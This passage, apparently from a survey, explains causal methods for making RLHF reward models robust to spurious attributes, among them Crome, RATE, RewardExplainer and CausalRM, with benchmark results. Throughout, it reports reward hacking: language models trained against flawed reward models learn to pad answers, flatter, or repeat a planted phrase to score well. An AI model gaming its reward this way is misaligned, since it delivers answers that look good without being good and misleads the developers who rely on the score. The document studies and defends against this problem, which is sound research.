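One causal remedy starts by naming a proxy for quality, such as length, which this literature calls a spurious attribute. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) want a score that would stay the same if only that attribute changed. Checking this directly would require pairs of answers that differ in nothing else, so they use a weaker condition, that the score be statistically independent of the attribute. For length, they group the answers by length and add a penalty to the training loss for differences between the groups' score distributions.

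In one test, the phrase "Yes, you are right." was added to the preferred answer with 80% probability and to the rejected answer otherwise. A language model trained against each reward model then generated 50 answers per question. With a standard reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 93% of questions. The penalty reduced this to 63%, and applying it separately to preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 20%.

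The version with separate penalties, which did better in that test, did badly in another. The researchers linked positive reviews to a particular topic, such as music in films, and then trained models to classify reviews. For film reviews that mentioned the topic, average accuracy was 74% with the standard reward model, 58% with the separate penalties and 88% with the single penalty. On restaurant reviews, both versions reached at least 97%. The paper leaves the reason for this trade-off to future work.

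In the effort example, good answers really are longer on average, so even a perfect measure of quality would correlate with length. To remove the correlation, the reward model has to use 0.6M − 0.3L, which penalises length. This score has an error of 1.1, compared with 0.67 for the score that ignores length, and the optimiser can now raise it by shortening answers. Wang and colleagues derive the independence condition from a graph in which no common cause links the attribute to the rest of the answer. They report that stronger penalties led their reward models to rank shorter answers higher, which could mean either that the models had lost a bias towards length or that they had gained a bias against it.

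### Training pairs that differ in one attribute

A second remedy creates the missing pairs with a language model. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), the method, called Crome, works as follows:

1. A language model lists attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites existing answers to make them better or worse on one attribute, and the training data label the better version as preferred.
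3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties. Neither answer addresses the new question, so differences in length or formatting shouldn't affect the score.
4. They keep the artificial pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

The language model has to list the right causal attributes, but nobody has to list the spurious ones. The paper proves that, under idealised conditions, the error in the learned weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. These conditions include perfect rewrites and causal attributes that don't affect the spurious ones. Real text will often violate the second condition, because a more detailed answer is usually longer.

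The researchers compared Crome with a standard reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. The first two rows are for models that compare two answers directly, and the last two are for models that score each answer separately.

| Test | Standard | RRM | Crome |
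|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Direct comparison, safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Separate scores, average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Separate scores, difficult chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |

Crome's advantage in selecting answers grew with the number of candidates. When each method chose the best of four, a language model judge preferred Crome's choice in 28% of cases and the standard model's in 14%. With 32 candidates, the figures were 45% and 22%. Part of the benefit seems to come from the model that writes the pairs. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B wrote them instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Crome's lead over RRM in direct comparisons fell from 5.3 points to 2.6.

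### Rewrites that change too much

Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their rewrites only approximate a change in one attribute. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* how such rewrites can mislead. They added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review began with a vowel. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if starting with a vowel had lowered the score by two points, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typing errors.

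The solution is to rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o turned the corrected review back into one that began with a vowel, and this version also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero, because neither contains the original errors. The method works if the rewriter makes the same kinds of unintended changes in both directions and those changes affect the score independently of the attribute under study.

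The measured effect of length on several leading reward models was much smaller with this method than in a simple comparison of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that reports of length bias may partly reflect faulty measurement. One reward model designed to reduce such biases improved less than it first appeared to, and may have begun to penalise complexity.

The same unintended changes can get into training data. If a rewriter tidies the prose whenever it corrects a fact, the reward model may learn to reward tidy prose. Crome's tie pairs partly counteract this because they include the rewritten answers.

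### Who names the attributes

A penalty on length does not address flattery, so researchers have tried to find spurious attributes automatically. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. They test each explanation by adding the attribute to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. Even after they trained the language model on the test results, fewer than half of its explanations passed.

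From 50 pairs of answers, the method found six suspicious attributes in one reward model, including padding, polished wording and repeating the user's own details. The researchers added these attributes to rejected answers and trained the reward model to keep rejecting those answers. Its accuracy on a test of reward hacking, where answers score well without being good, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Adding the same amount of ordinary preference data instead raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on finding the attributes.

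Someone also has to decide which attributes are spurious, and He and colleagues used a language model to help decide. One of the six attributes they treated as spurious was giving a precise range of uncertainty. An accurate range makes an answer better, so a reward model that learned to ignore it would lose useful information.

Another approach ties the reward more closely to what the user asked. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a decoder to reconstruct a question from its answer, on the theory that padding and flattery don't help with reconstruction. They use the reconstruction error to adjust the reward model's training. For a 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, but accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.7% to 88.2% because refusing a harmful request can look like failing to answer it.

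People can also supply the missing information. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), people explain why they prefer one option, and the method uses reasons such as "avoids collisions" to direct the reward model to the relevant features. The paper reports up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other methods when conditions change. The tests used agents' behaviour rather than written answers.

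### Accuracy before and after optimisation

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to learn which attributes are causal and which are spurious. Their method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal summary of an answer into two parts and calculates the score from the first. Training pushes information that predicts preference out of the second part.

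This criterion alone can't separate causes from proxies. In the effort example, length qualifies for the first part because it predicts preference. The method still did well in tests. When the researchers added a stock phrase mostly to preferred answers in the training data, CausalRM's accuracy on similar dialogues fell by 1.7 points, while a standard reward model's fell by 11.4.

They also trained language models against four reward models on mathematics problems whose final answers they could check. Before this training, the language model got 66.9% right.

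| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs of answers | Correct final answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM, which compresses the summary to keep only information relevant to preference, scored less than two points below the standard model on pairs. After optimisation, the gap was almost 20 points. Reward models with similar benchmark scores can therefore perform very differently when a language model trains against them.

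Best-of-n tests often apply much less pressure than this. The KL divergence for best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 2.5 for the 32 candidates in Crome's largest comparison. Gao and colleagues went up to 10 with the same method. Crome's growing advantage is encouraging, but it wasn't tested in the range where Gao and colleagues saw true scores decline.

Optimising a score more strongly can raise or lower quality, depending partly on the score's largest errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat a score as the sum of the true goal and an error. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the goal's average value keeps rising as the required score rises. In another example, extreme errors are far more common and tend to occur where the goal is low. With one choice of parameters, doubling an already high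 required score cuts the goal's average value to about a quarter. A benchmark of ordinary answers contains few of these extreme cases.

Developers can also collect new human comparisons during training and refit the reward model. As with the payment record, this lowers the weight on length if padding varies between answers and people don't reward it. Wang and colleagues' graph includes a direct arrow from the spurious attribute to people's judgements, since people may simply like longer or more flattering answers. Length is then a cause of preference, and a reward model that predicts preference correctly will reward it. To remove the reward for length, developers need a measure of quality other than people's preferences.
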